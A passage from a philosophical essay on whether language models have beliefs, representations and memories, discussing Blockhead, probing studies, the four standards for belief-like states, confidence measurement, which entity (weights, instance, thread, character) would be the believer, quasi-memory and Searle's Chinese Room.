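He claimed only that some ways of producing replies, such as looking them up, don't count as thinking. He allowed that a thinker might work differently from us. If Martians traded with us and enjoyed our films, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because psychologists then discovered that their minds worked on different principles.

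*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, something in its conversation should show that it is unintelligent. One possible sign is that it can't discuss this morning's news, because the programmers wrote its replies earlier. Block had already considered this and answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

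The machine would also have to be impossibly large. Suppose each position in a conversation can hold any of 50,000 tokens, and the conversation is 100 tokens long, which is only a few sentences. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Most of these strings are nonsense, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were sensible, there would still be 10³⁷⁰ to store, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's own rough estimate for an hour's conversation was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the user might say, so that the number of branches depends only on the user's side. If the user contributes half of the 100 tokens, this still leaves 50,000⁵⁰, or about 10²³⁵, branches.

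Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is. Someone could amend that view to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a store that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. But that adds a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who makes the amendment concedes Block's point. Nobody could actually build Blockhead, because its table would be too large. A long and sensible conversation on unexpected subjects is therefore excellent evidence that a real machine is doing more than looking up whole replies, even if the conversation isn't sufficient for thought.

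### Why language models are not Blockheads

A language model with a trillion weights stores everything it has learned in those weights, which are far too few to hold anything like Block's table. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but also that they have a limited capacity to memorise and produce text that isn't in the training data.

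A sceptic can still hold that a model stores fragments and combines them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table returns only what somebody has put into it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. So testing the sceptic's view means giving a model problems that its training didn't cover.

One such test used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. In one version, they removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data. The model still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time when tested on ordinary games. A table of the training games would have had no entry for many of those positions.

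Yetman also describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed a model 60 colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then reassigned the names systematically, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model still scored 36 per cent, though it could hardly have memorised these pairings. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13 per cent. The model had apparently learned something about how colours are arranged.

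Yetman concludes that language models don't always rely on look-up, though they surely do sometimes. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be doing little more than recalling a phrase.

### Information, use and error

Computing answers instead of looking them up isn't enough for belief either, since a pocket calculator does that too. Many philosophers would add that a believer must have inner states that represent how things are. On this view, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

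Yetman measures information by how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If *H*(*X*) is our uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*, the information that *Y* carries about *X* is

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

Suppose the robot's owner leaves her keys in the drawer half the time and on the hook half the time. Before we look at the robot's internal state, our uncertainty about where the keys are is 1 bit. If the state matches the keys' location nine times out of ten, wherever they are, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the keys' location.

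An object can carry information about something without representing it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets rather than the ink because people use it to find their way and would go wrong if someone redrew it. Someone who used the map only to mop up spilled milk wouldn't be using its information about the streets.

Othello-GPT meets both of these conditions quite well. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activity so that a probe would classify a square as having changed colour, the model switched to moves that would have been legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that the model combines many local rules, some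 of which conflict, so it may not have a single consistent representation of the board.

The possibility of error is harder to explain. A certain state in a frog's brain might usually occur when a fly goes past, but occasionally when a bee does. We want to say that the frog is mistaken about the bee. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and it fails when a bee sets it off.

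### Swampman and the history of a model

If a state gets its function from its history, something without the right history represents nothing, however well it works. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends by name and seems to go on writing his articles. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because Swampman has never met them. Davidson also didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

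This seems right about memory. Swampman wasn't at any of the parties he describes, so he doesn't remember them. It is much less clear that he has no beliefs. He can give correct directions to the house and go there himself, and it is hard to explain this without saying that he thinks the house is there. Someone who thinks belief requires a history could answer that Swampman will soon have one, since every day he spends with the friends connects him to them. But then he acquires his beliefs about them gradually while his behaviour stays the same, and an interpretationist will say that nothing worth calling belief has changed.

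We can tell the same story about a machine. Suppose a faulty disk fills with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained model. A model run from that disk on the same software would answer every question as the trained model does, although it had never learned anything. Real models get their weights from training, and so do their copies, since the copied weights come from the original's training. The question for them is whether training is the right kind of history.

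Millière and Buckner think that learning to predict the next token can give states the function of tracking features of text, such as whether a subject is singular. It is less obvious that this training can give them the function of tracking the world. They report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training can do so. When people reward a model for accurate answers, training preserves the states that help produce those answers, and the states acquire the function of tracking the facts. If one of them then marks Sydney as the capital of Australia, it has failed to perform its function, as the frog's state did with the bee.

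A difficulty like the frog's arises here. Raters reward answers they think are true, and some of those answers are false. So training may have selected states for tracking what is true, or for tracking what raters accept. Checking answers automatically, by running a program or verifying a proof, reduces this problem but works for fewer subjects.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

A state could represent something without being a belief. Othello-GPT represents the board, but a model might also represent what a character in a story thinks or what its user hopes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an inner state that seems to mark sentences as true or false functions as a belief.

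| Standard | What it requires | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks mostly the right sentences as true where the model should know the answer | One that marks any sentence about a capital city as true |
| Coherence | Its markings fit together logically and survive rewording | One that marks both "the keys are in the drawer" and "the keys are not in the drawer" as true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | One that marks truths about numbers but has nothing to do with truth in sentences about cities |
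| Use | The model relies on it, in a way suited to belief, to produce its output | One that researchers can read, but can also reverse without changing what the model does |

A state can meet each standard to varying degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough that talking about beliefs is useful.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and true beliefs explain it better. They compare a model to a speaker of an unknown language. To work out what she believes, we start with subjects she is probably right about, such as whether it is raining, and leave monetary policy until later. But if researchers test an internal state only on settled facts, they can't tell whether it marks what is true or something narrower, such as what is both true and easy to check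 online.

In an imagined test of use, researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. It picks the umbrella. They then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it picks the newspaper. This would be evidence that the model had been relying on that state. In general the test is harder to apply, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. For example, true beliefs help both an honest person and a liar, but the two people say different things.

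Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them all with one probe. Uniformity therefore looks more like a condition for detecting belief than a criterion for having it. The other three criteria are more plausibly part of what "belief" means, although Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly for their usefulness too.

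### Probes and the word "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein developed these standards after finding that existing probes failed at a basic level. The experiments appear in Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), *Still no lie detector for language models*, and in a shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, which names the model as LLaMA 30b. They tested two existing methods, one from Azaria and Mitchell and one from Burns and colleagues. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues used no labels and instead looked for a state that behaved coherently, for example by giving a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one.

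Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method was also fragile. A coherent state need not be the model's own view, because many other things are coherent too, such as what most Westerners believe.

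Later research suggests how a probe can go wrong like this. Friedman and Duede describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two relevant directions in models' internal activity. One depends on whether a sentence is true, and the other also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. As a simplified example, let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences ends up measuring *t* + 2*tp*:

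| Sentence | *t* | *p* | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If a positive reading means "true", this probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly, even though the activity it reads contains enough information to classify both correctly.

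Two models in *Represented but misread* (2026) showed a similar reversal. When the models had learned only to predict text, a probe trained on simple affirmative sentences separated true from false negated sentences the wrong way round. The measure of separation was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, where zero means no separation. The probe seems to have tracked whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not". Both models also answered "False" to nearly everything. After further training on example answers, the models answered well, and the separation rose to 0.69 and 3.05. But even before that training, other probes could separate true from false negated sentences about as well as possible. The models had the information but weren't using it properly in their answers, so accuracy and use have to be separate standards.

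How well a probe has to do also depends on the question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes probes trained on simple sentences and tests them on sentences joined by "and" or "or", mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. It counts a probe as generalising if it does better than chance. That is a reasonable test of whether anything carries over, but a person who did only slightly better than chance at seeing that "Paris is in France and Proust was French" follows from its two halves would hardly seem to have a coherent view.

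Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. They used simple probes, with controls, on models' overall internal activity and on single attention heads. In large models, accuracy and use were strong. The probes distinguished true sentences from false ones, and pushing the activity along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did. The directions were also consistent across topics when the training data were varied, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads.

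They take this to support the view that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, on which a belief is any state that plays the right role. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could show much less. But coherence, the standard those probes failed most obviously, is still the weakest of the four. It would matter where the incoherence lies, because we easily forgive a believer who loses track of a long sentence with three negations, but not one who thinks that the keys both are and aren't in the drawer.

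### From representations to beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein ask what else a model would need. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On nearly every theory, having beliefs and desires is a matter of having inner representations, dispositions to act, or both.
2. Language models have inner representations of the world.
3. The evidence doesn't settle whether they have robust dispositions to act.
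4. So it doesn't settle whether they have beliefs and desires.

In the second step, they review what different theories require of a representation. Besides information and influence on behaviour, some theories require that the system reason with its representations in familiar ways, or that the relations among them mirror those among the things represented, as on a map. Others require a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions, with training as the process of selection, so anyone who denies that models represent the world needs a theory they haven't considered or a stricter reading of one they have.

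The third step depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A robot might have a state that marks the keys as being in the drawer, and say so when asked, but plan a route to the kitchen when asked to fetch them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the way models play games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of real plans. Smolin and Wilder later found that one degree of belief predicts many of a model's decisions, which is further evidence of stability, although single decisions aren't plans. Someone who thinks Strawson's motionless Weather Watchers have beliefs may not think belief requires dispositions to act.

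### Measuring how sure a model is

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who say a model is 80 per cent confident mean it literally. Keeling and Street think models may well have degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they doubt that we can measure those degrees. As Millière and Buckner explain, Keeling and Street find a problem with each of the three common methods of measuring them.

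Researchers can ask the model how sure it is. But the software samples tokens partly at random, so the same model may output "80 per cent" once and "70 per cent" the next time.

They can also ask the question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Suppose the robot's owner asks whether her keys are in the drawer and, at a temperature of 1, its model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. A temperature of *T* raises both numbers to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to one. At 0.5, "yes" gets 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent of the answers. At 2, it gets about 67 per cent. The owner can change these figures by adjusting the setting, but that surely doesn't change how confident the robot is.

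The remaining method is to read the model's token probabilities directly, but the probability of a word isn't a degree of belief in a claim. If asked where the keys are, the model might give "drawer" a probability of 0.5 and "hall" 0.4 because "drawer" and "hall drawer" are both natural ways to give the same answer. Its confidence that the keys are in the drawer could be 0.9, the sum of the two, or some other value.

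These are good reasons not to trust any one measurement. They are weaker when different measurements agree, as they did for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study. Random choices and quirks of wording would be unlikely to produce the same degree of belief in a bet, a screening decision and a stated probability.

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can tell belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Tomas, who is allergic to nuts, reaches for an unlabelled cake. The robot may treat the cake as containing nuts and stop him, even though it thinks the cake probably contains none. The state that guides the robot could fit with its other states, affect what it does and occur across many topics, so a probe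 might classify it as a belief that the cake contains nuts.

To tell belief from acceptance, we need to change the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and mostly stay the same when only the stakes change, while what we accept varies with the stakes. If the robot's owner, who has no allergy, asks about the same cake and the robot says the cake is probably free of nuts, it had only accepted the claim for Tomas's sake. If it gives them both the same answer, and changes that answer when it finds the list of ingredients, it is behaving like a believer.

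The surrounding conversation complicates this, because it can supply evidence or just a story to go along with. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes' readings of a sentence can depend on related sentences that come before it. We would expect this if the model were updating a belief, but also if it were accepting a premise for the sake of the conversation, so the readings don't distinguish between the two.

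Friedman and Duede support their case for starting from behaviour with research on electric fish, which find their way in the dark by producing electric fields. Neuroscientists had studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mostly communication from other fish, and that prey produces signals over a small area. When they tried small-area signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

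Behaviour does not always show what produced it, however. In Yetman's example, Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven, and arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn". More trips would help to decide between these, since a closed road would defeat the rule but not necessarily the map. With Blockhead, no amount of varied questioning within the hour would reveal the table, so we would have to look inside to find it.

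## Which thing would be the believer or rememberer

Anyone who looks inside a system for the belief that the keys are in the drawer also has to say whose belief it would be. This question hardly ever comes up with people, but it does with the household robot. The instance that met Tomas last Tuesday ended when its conversation did, and today's instance, which warns him about the cake, has only received a note about him, yet Tomas would say without hesitation that the robot met him.

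### The candidates

The weights last longest, but they don't change when the robot sees the keys. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that we talk to the weights, partly because they don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. He also denies that we talk to the hardware, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, on chips that are handling other people's conversations at the same time.

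Chalmers thinks that when we talk to an LLM, we are talking to a "thread". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances in which the software passes each new instance the history of the conversation. Chalmers says threads have "quasi-beliefs", which a system has whenever we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map also has quasi-beliefs, so having them doesn't settle whether a thread has beliefs.

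Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also treat each conversation as roughly one agent, but they think its beliefs are real. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. He thinks looking for one set of beliefs for a whole model is misguided.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour either a single instance that runs on one model throughout or a character. They define a character, or persona, as a stable set of apparent beliefs, values and traits, such as those of the helpful assistant that developers train most chatbots to present. The robot also has a camera, a body and a store of notes, so the whole agent is another candidate.

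If machines can perceive, remember and believe at all, the candidates differ roughly as follows:

| Candidate | What it could perceive | What it could remember | What it could believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing that happens in the flat | General facts from training | General facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France |
| One instance | Whatever enters its context window | What it took in earlier in the conversation | General facts, and what it has learned in the conversation |
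| The character | What the instance takes in while presenting it | The same, though it may also seem to remember an invented past | Whatever suits the character, perhaps including things the model represents as false |
| The whole agent | What reaches its camera and microphones | Facts about earlier days, through its notes | Whatever its model and notes together lead it to act on |

### Two instances told opposite things

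Suppose the owner tells the assistant on her phone that her keys are in the hall drawer, while her son tells the assistant on his laptop that he has taken them to school. Both assistants run on the same weights but have no shared store. When someone asks where the keys are, the assistant on the phone answers "in the drawer" and the one on the laptop answers "at school".

If the weights are the believer, they believe both things. That ascription is no use to an interpretationist because it doesn't predict which answer either user will get, whereas ascribing one belief to each instance predicts both answers. A person who heard both stories would also notice that they conflict, but no information passes between the conversations, so the instances look more like two believers who had the same education.

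Beckmann and Butlin discuss this objection when considering the view that a character is one mind wherever it appears. They reply that such a mind would have many independent branches, which could hold different beliefs just as a person does at different times. The comparison is not very close, because someone who changes her mind about the keys has usually learned something that made her give up the old belief, while the two assistants could go on disagreeing indefinitely.

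The whole agent is a better candidate for the believer or rememberer when the assistants share a store. If both assistants save notes to one database, tomorrow's instance may receive both notes, point out that they conflict and ask who had the keys last. The agent is then like a person who heard two stories on the same day and has only just compared them.

Instances can also come to differ without being told different things. Smolin and Wilder, who found that one degree of belief predicts many of a model's decisions, also ran a branching test on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason five times about a case, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time. The 30 cases in each domain gave 750 answers per model.

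They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers about a case came from the reasoning that the answers shared:

share = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

Suppose the branches' average answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers within each branch do too. Both variances are then 100, so the share of the total variance that comes from differences between branches is 100/200, or 0.5. The actual shares were typically around 0.5, so the shared reasoning explained about half of the variation.

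A second experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all three likelihood estimates and 13 decisions after each one. One branch's estimates usually predicted another branch's decisions to some extent, and vice versa. Predictions within the same branch were generally better, sometimes much better. It seems that instances start with similar beliefs because they share weights, and that their own reasoning then makes those beliefs diverge.

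This is a good reason to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's, but it doesn't prove that each instance is a separate believer. A doctor who thinks about the same patient on five mornings may reach five different estimates and still be one believer. Unlike the instances, though, she can remember her earlier estimates.

### A conversation continued on a different model

Suppose the owner is talking to the robot when its software switches from a fast model to a more capable one. Chalmers would say the thread continues, because the new model receives the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over. The new model cannot use the numbers the old one computed for earlier tokens, so it has to process the whole transcript again with its own weights.

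They use an experiment on Claude to illustrate what could be lost if software switched models partway through a line. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending "had to grab it". A state representing the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and the line ended with "rabbit". If the software had switched models after the first two words, the new model would have received the words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and it might have ended the line with "habit".

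If the owner has said that her keys are in the drawer, however, the new model can read this in the transcript and tell her. A thread keeps whatever somebody has put into words, and that gives her most of what she needs from a belief about her keys. It is more doubtful that the new model remembers the conversation, because it took no part in it. Its position is closer to Kent's when he hears about his accident from Gray.

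Even when the model stays the same, moving a conversation to another server usually requires recomputing the stored numbers from the transcript, with almost identical results. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the conversation then involves one instance whose states the software rebuilds or a series of instances. If rebuilding counted as relearning, a chatbot might forget and relearn a conversation several times without its user noticing.

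The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind lasts through even an ordinary conversation. He thinks the steps that produce successive tokens are linked only by the transcript and the similarity of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers are a much richer link. Llama 3 70B keeps 8 sets of numbers in each of its 80 layers for each earlier token, so a token that follows 100 others can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 sets. The quantity of information doesn't make the link psychological, but the "rabbit" plan is some evidence that the link can be.

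Congdon raises a different problem for threads. The software could alternate between two models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. But when two friends tell a coherent story by taking turns to add a word, there are the same two storytellers throughout.

### Copying the robot

Suppose that, just after the robot sees the keys at 9:04, the software copies the instance's whole internal state. The next day, a second robot arrives, loaded with the same model and the copied state. Both robots say, "I saw your keys in the hall drawer."

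The second robot has as good a claim as the first to believe that the keys are there. Unlike Swampman's, its information comes from a real encounter with the keys. But Martin and Deutscher require a rememberer to have personally observed the thing remembered. The second robot was in a warehouse at 9:04, when the keys were seen, so by this criterion it does not remember them.

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, calls this the previous awareness condition and asks whether it is just a rule about the word "remember". To find out, he defines a wider notion, quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an event if his knowledge of it corresponds to a past "cognitive and sensory state" of somebody who was aware of the event at the time. He must not have inferred this knowledge from present evidence such as diaries or photographs. Remembering is the special case in which the past state was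 his own. Shoemaker also takes remembering to require an appropriate causal connection with the past state, so it is natural to require one for quasi-memory too.

Quasi-memory is useful for describing imagined cases in which a person divides, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up able to describe his last birthday party. They are two people, so they can't both be him, and choosing one seems arbitrary. We may not know whether either of them remembers the party, but we can say that both quasi-remember it. *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* mentions that the notion also helps philosophers who explain being the same person over time in terms of memory, since their explanation would be circular if "memory" already meant memory of one's own experiences.

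If machines can have the states that Shoemaker describes, the second robot quasi-remembers the keys. Its owner can rely on it for the keys' location as she relies on the first. If the software had copied only the note "keys in hall drawer", the second robot would just be reading a record.

But the owner can't rely on everything the second robot says. Shoemaker points out that a woman who remembers John shouting may have mistaken another man for John. If she accurately remembers shouting herself, she can't have mistaken somebody else for herself. Quasi-memory doesn't rule out this mistake. The second robot could be right about every detail of the drawer but wrong that it was the one looking. If the first robot scratched the drawer at 9:04, both robots will say they did it.

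The robots' bodies help to identify which one was in the hall. But if a company copies a chatbot's conversation to two servers and deletes the original, there may be no reason to favour one copy over the other. Both continue the same conversation, so it seems best to say only that both quasi-remember it.

*Further thoughts on memory* discusses an objection by the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who thinks that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of a person's psychology, so a memory transplanted into a different mind would lose some of its content. The case of the copied robot largely avoids this problem because the second robot has the same weights as the first and receives its whole state. The copied numbers would be useless in a robot with a different model.

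### Characters and played beliefs

Some users report that a new character has emerged in long conversations with a chatbot, and they often believe it is conscious. Chalmers calls this character Aura. On one view that Beckmann and Butlin consider, a mind ends when the character changes, even in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a user tells the assistant where her keys are, and the conversation gradually turns it into Aura. Aura can still tell her where they are, but on this view it only quasi-remembers what the assistant heard, because a different mind heard it. It is simpler to say that one instance heard it and then changed character, as people can after a brain injury.

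A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin also suggests that characters depend on what an instance retains. They took an Aura conversation in Qwen 3 32B and shifted some of the stored numbers for the model's own earlier replies towards the ordinary assistant, without changing the text. When they asked "Who are you?" ten times, the original instance always called itself a ghost in the machine, while the altered one always called itself a language model.

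Murray Shanahan describes models as playing a distribution of characters at once. Suppose a chatbot is playing a sailor, and a user asks where he was born. It says Bristol, but if she runs the same request again, it may say Cork. A sailor from either city would fit the conversation up to that point. On the "mere roleplayers" view, nobody really has the sailor's beliefs, just as nobody really has Hamlet's.

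Shevlin objects in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that talk about Hamlet's beliefs works because an author and an actor with real beliefs produce his behaviour. If a model has no beliefs, we need another explanation of why ascribing beliefs to its character predicts what it does. Its training on human writing explains part of this, but Shevlin doubts that it is enough to explain assistants that keep a stable personality while searching the web and analysing pictures. The difficulty is clearer with the robot. An actor playing a man who thinks his keys are in a drawer still looks for his own keys where he really left them. If the robot's "played" belief guides everything it does about the keys, the robot has no other belief about them to contrast with the played one.

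Played and real beliefs are easier to separate when a character believes something that the model otherwise represents as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. Their Charles Darwin, for example, believes that an invisible ether carries light. They had the model state one of the character's false beliefs and then asked if it was sure, since many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief, and used a truth probe on which 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

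| Training in the character | Stood by the false belief | Reasoned from it | Probe's shift towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |

After the lighter training, the model stood by truths 65 per cent of the time when the character would have accepted them too, so a general tendency to back down doesn't explain the 14 per cent. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. By Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*, this Darwin doesn't believe in the ether, because he gives it up too easily and seldom draws conclusions from it. The deeper training used a written description of the character's outlook and the model's own self-descriptions in that role. It produced something much more like a believer, although the probe's reading changed only a little.

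A belief that a model expresses while playing a role can meet many of the behavioural criteria for belief, but telling the model to play Darwin isn't enough to make it meet them. When the ordinary assistant says that Paris is the capital of France, its claim agrees with what the model represents as true, and calling the claim part of a role gives us no reason to doubt the belief. We have more reason for doubt when the assistant tells the owner that it has been looking forward all day to her coming home.

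## How imagined machines can mislead

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known imagined machine in philosophy. Much of the argument about it concerns which thing in the room, if any, would understand Chinese.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle responded to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most of us would say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could also answer such questions, and some AI researchers held that it literally understood the stories.

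Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, which they call "questions", and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that they call "answers". He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. His answers, including those about the hamburger, are as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't know that anyone has mentioned a hamburger.

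The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His argument applies to belief and perception as well as understanding, because his wider concern was intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something. If the symbols mean nothing to the system, it can't believe that the man left hungry.

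### The systems reply

Many critics answered Searle with the systems reply, which holds that the man, the rule book, the notes and the stores of symbols together form a system that understands Chinese. On this view, the man does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand stories.

Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and the Chinese symbols, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant. He concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, since it is only a part of him.

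Searle argued that if he memorised the rules for answering questions in Chinese, he still wouldn't understand the language, and so neither would any system inside him. That follows only if a man must understand whatever some part of him understands. Block and the philosopher David Cole objected that memorising the rules would produce something like two people in one head. Cole suggested asking in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be Searle's or draw on his memories or opinions, so if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle.

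Searle objected that the only reason to believe in a second mind in the Chinese room is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He was right that the systems reply doesn't prove that anything in the room understands. But Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't refute a restated version of strong AI, which claims that running the program creates something that understands, whether or not that thing is what runs the program.

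Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, much like the household robot. Searle answered that he could do the computer's job there too. He wouldn't know that some of the symbols came from the camera and others moved the arms, and he wouldn't see what was in front of the robot. This is true of Searle, but not necessarily of the robot. If we asked the robot in Chinese what it saw, it might mention the keys, whereas Searle could tell us only about his work with the instruction books.

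### Changing the speed and the size

Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", an imagined case that pushes readers towards a conclusion. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), in their reflections on Searle's paper in *The Mind's I*, compare such cases to the output of a machine with five knobs. The knobs control what the imagined system is made of, how closely it copies the brain, how big it is, who or what does the work, and how fast it runs. Searle chose a system made of paper, with a program that deals in concepts, the size of a room, and operated by a man at a slow pace.

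An imagined case in which a man does a machine's computations by hand can leave out how slow he would be. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) cites an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A man doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about two billion additions and multiplications for each token, so the man would spend more than sixty years on every token.

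Dennett thought a machine's speed could affect whether it has a mind, not just how we react to it. Suppose two machines run the same program, but one is a million times slower. Only the fast one could steer a body through the world, and Dennett was willing to say that only the fast one had a mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, he argued, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, though speed still affects whether a robot is useful. But even if speed is irrelevant to understanding, slowness can influence our verdict, because it is hard to think of a machine as a speaker if it takes sixty years to produce a word.

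The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a case that changes several features of Searle's Chinese room at once. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, but a tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain sets off each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have done so. She talks and acts as she always has. Like Searle in the room, the demon carries out every step and needn't understand a word she says. Yet Searle agreed that she still thinks, because her neurons have the right causal powers and "just need some help from the demon".

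This concession weakens the original argument. In the Chinese Room, we were supposed to conclude that nothing understands Chinese because the person doing the work doesn't, but in Haugeland's case the worker's ignorance makes no difference. Searle can still distinguish the two cases by saying that neurons have something that paper lacks, but he needs a reason for that claim that is independent of the Chinese Room.

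Hofstadter and Dennett then imagine the woman's brain enlarged to the size of the Earth, with a human-sized demon working at a human pace. The organisation is the same, but it is now much easier to think about the demon plodding from synapse to synapse than about the woman.

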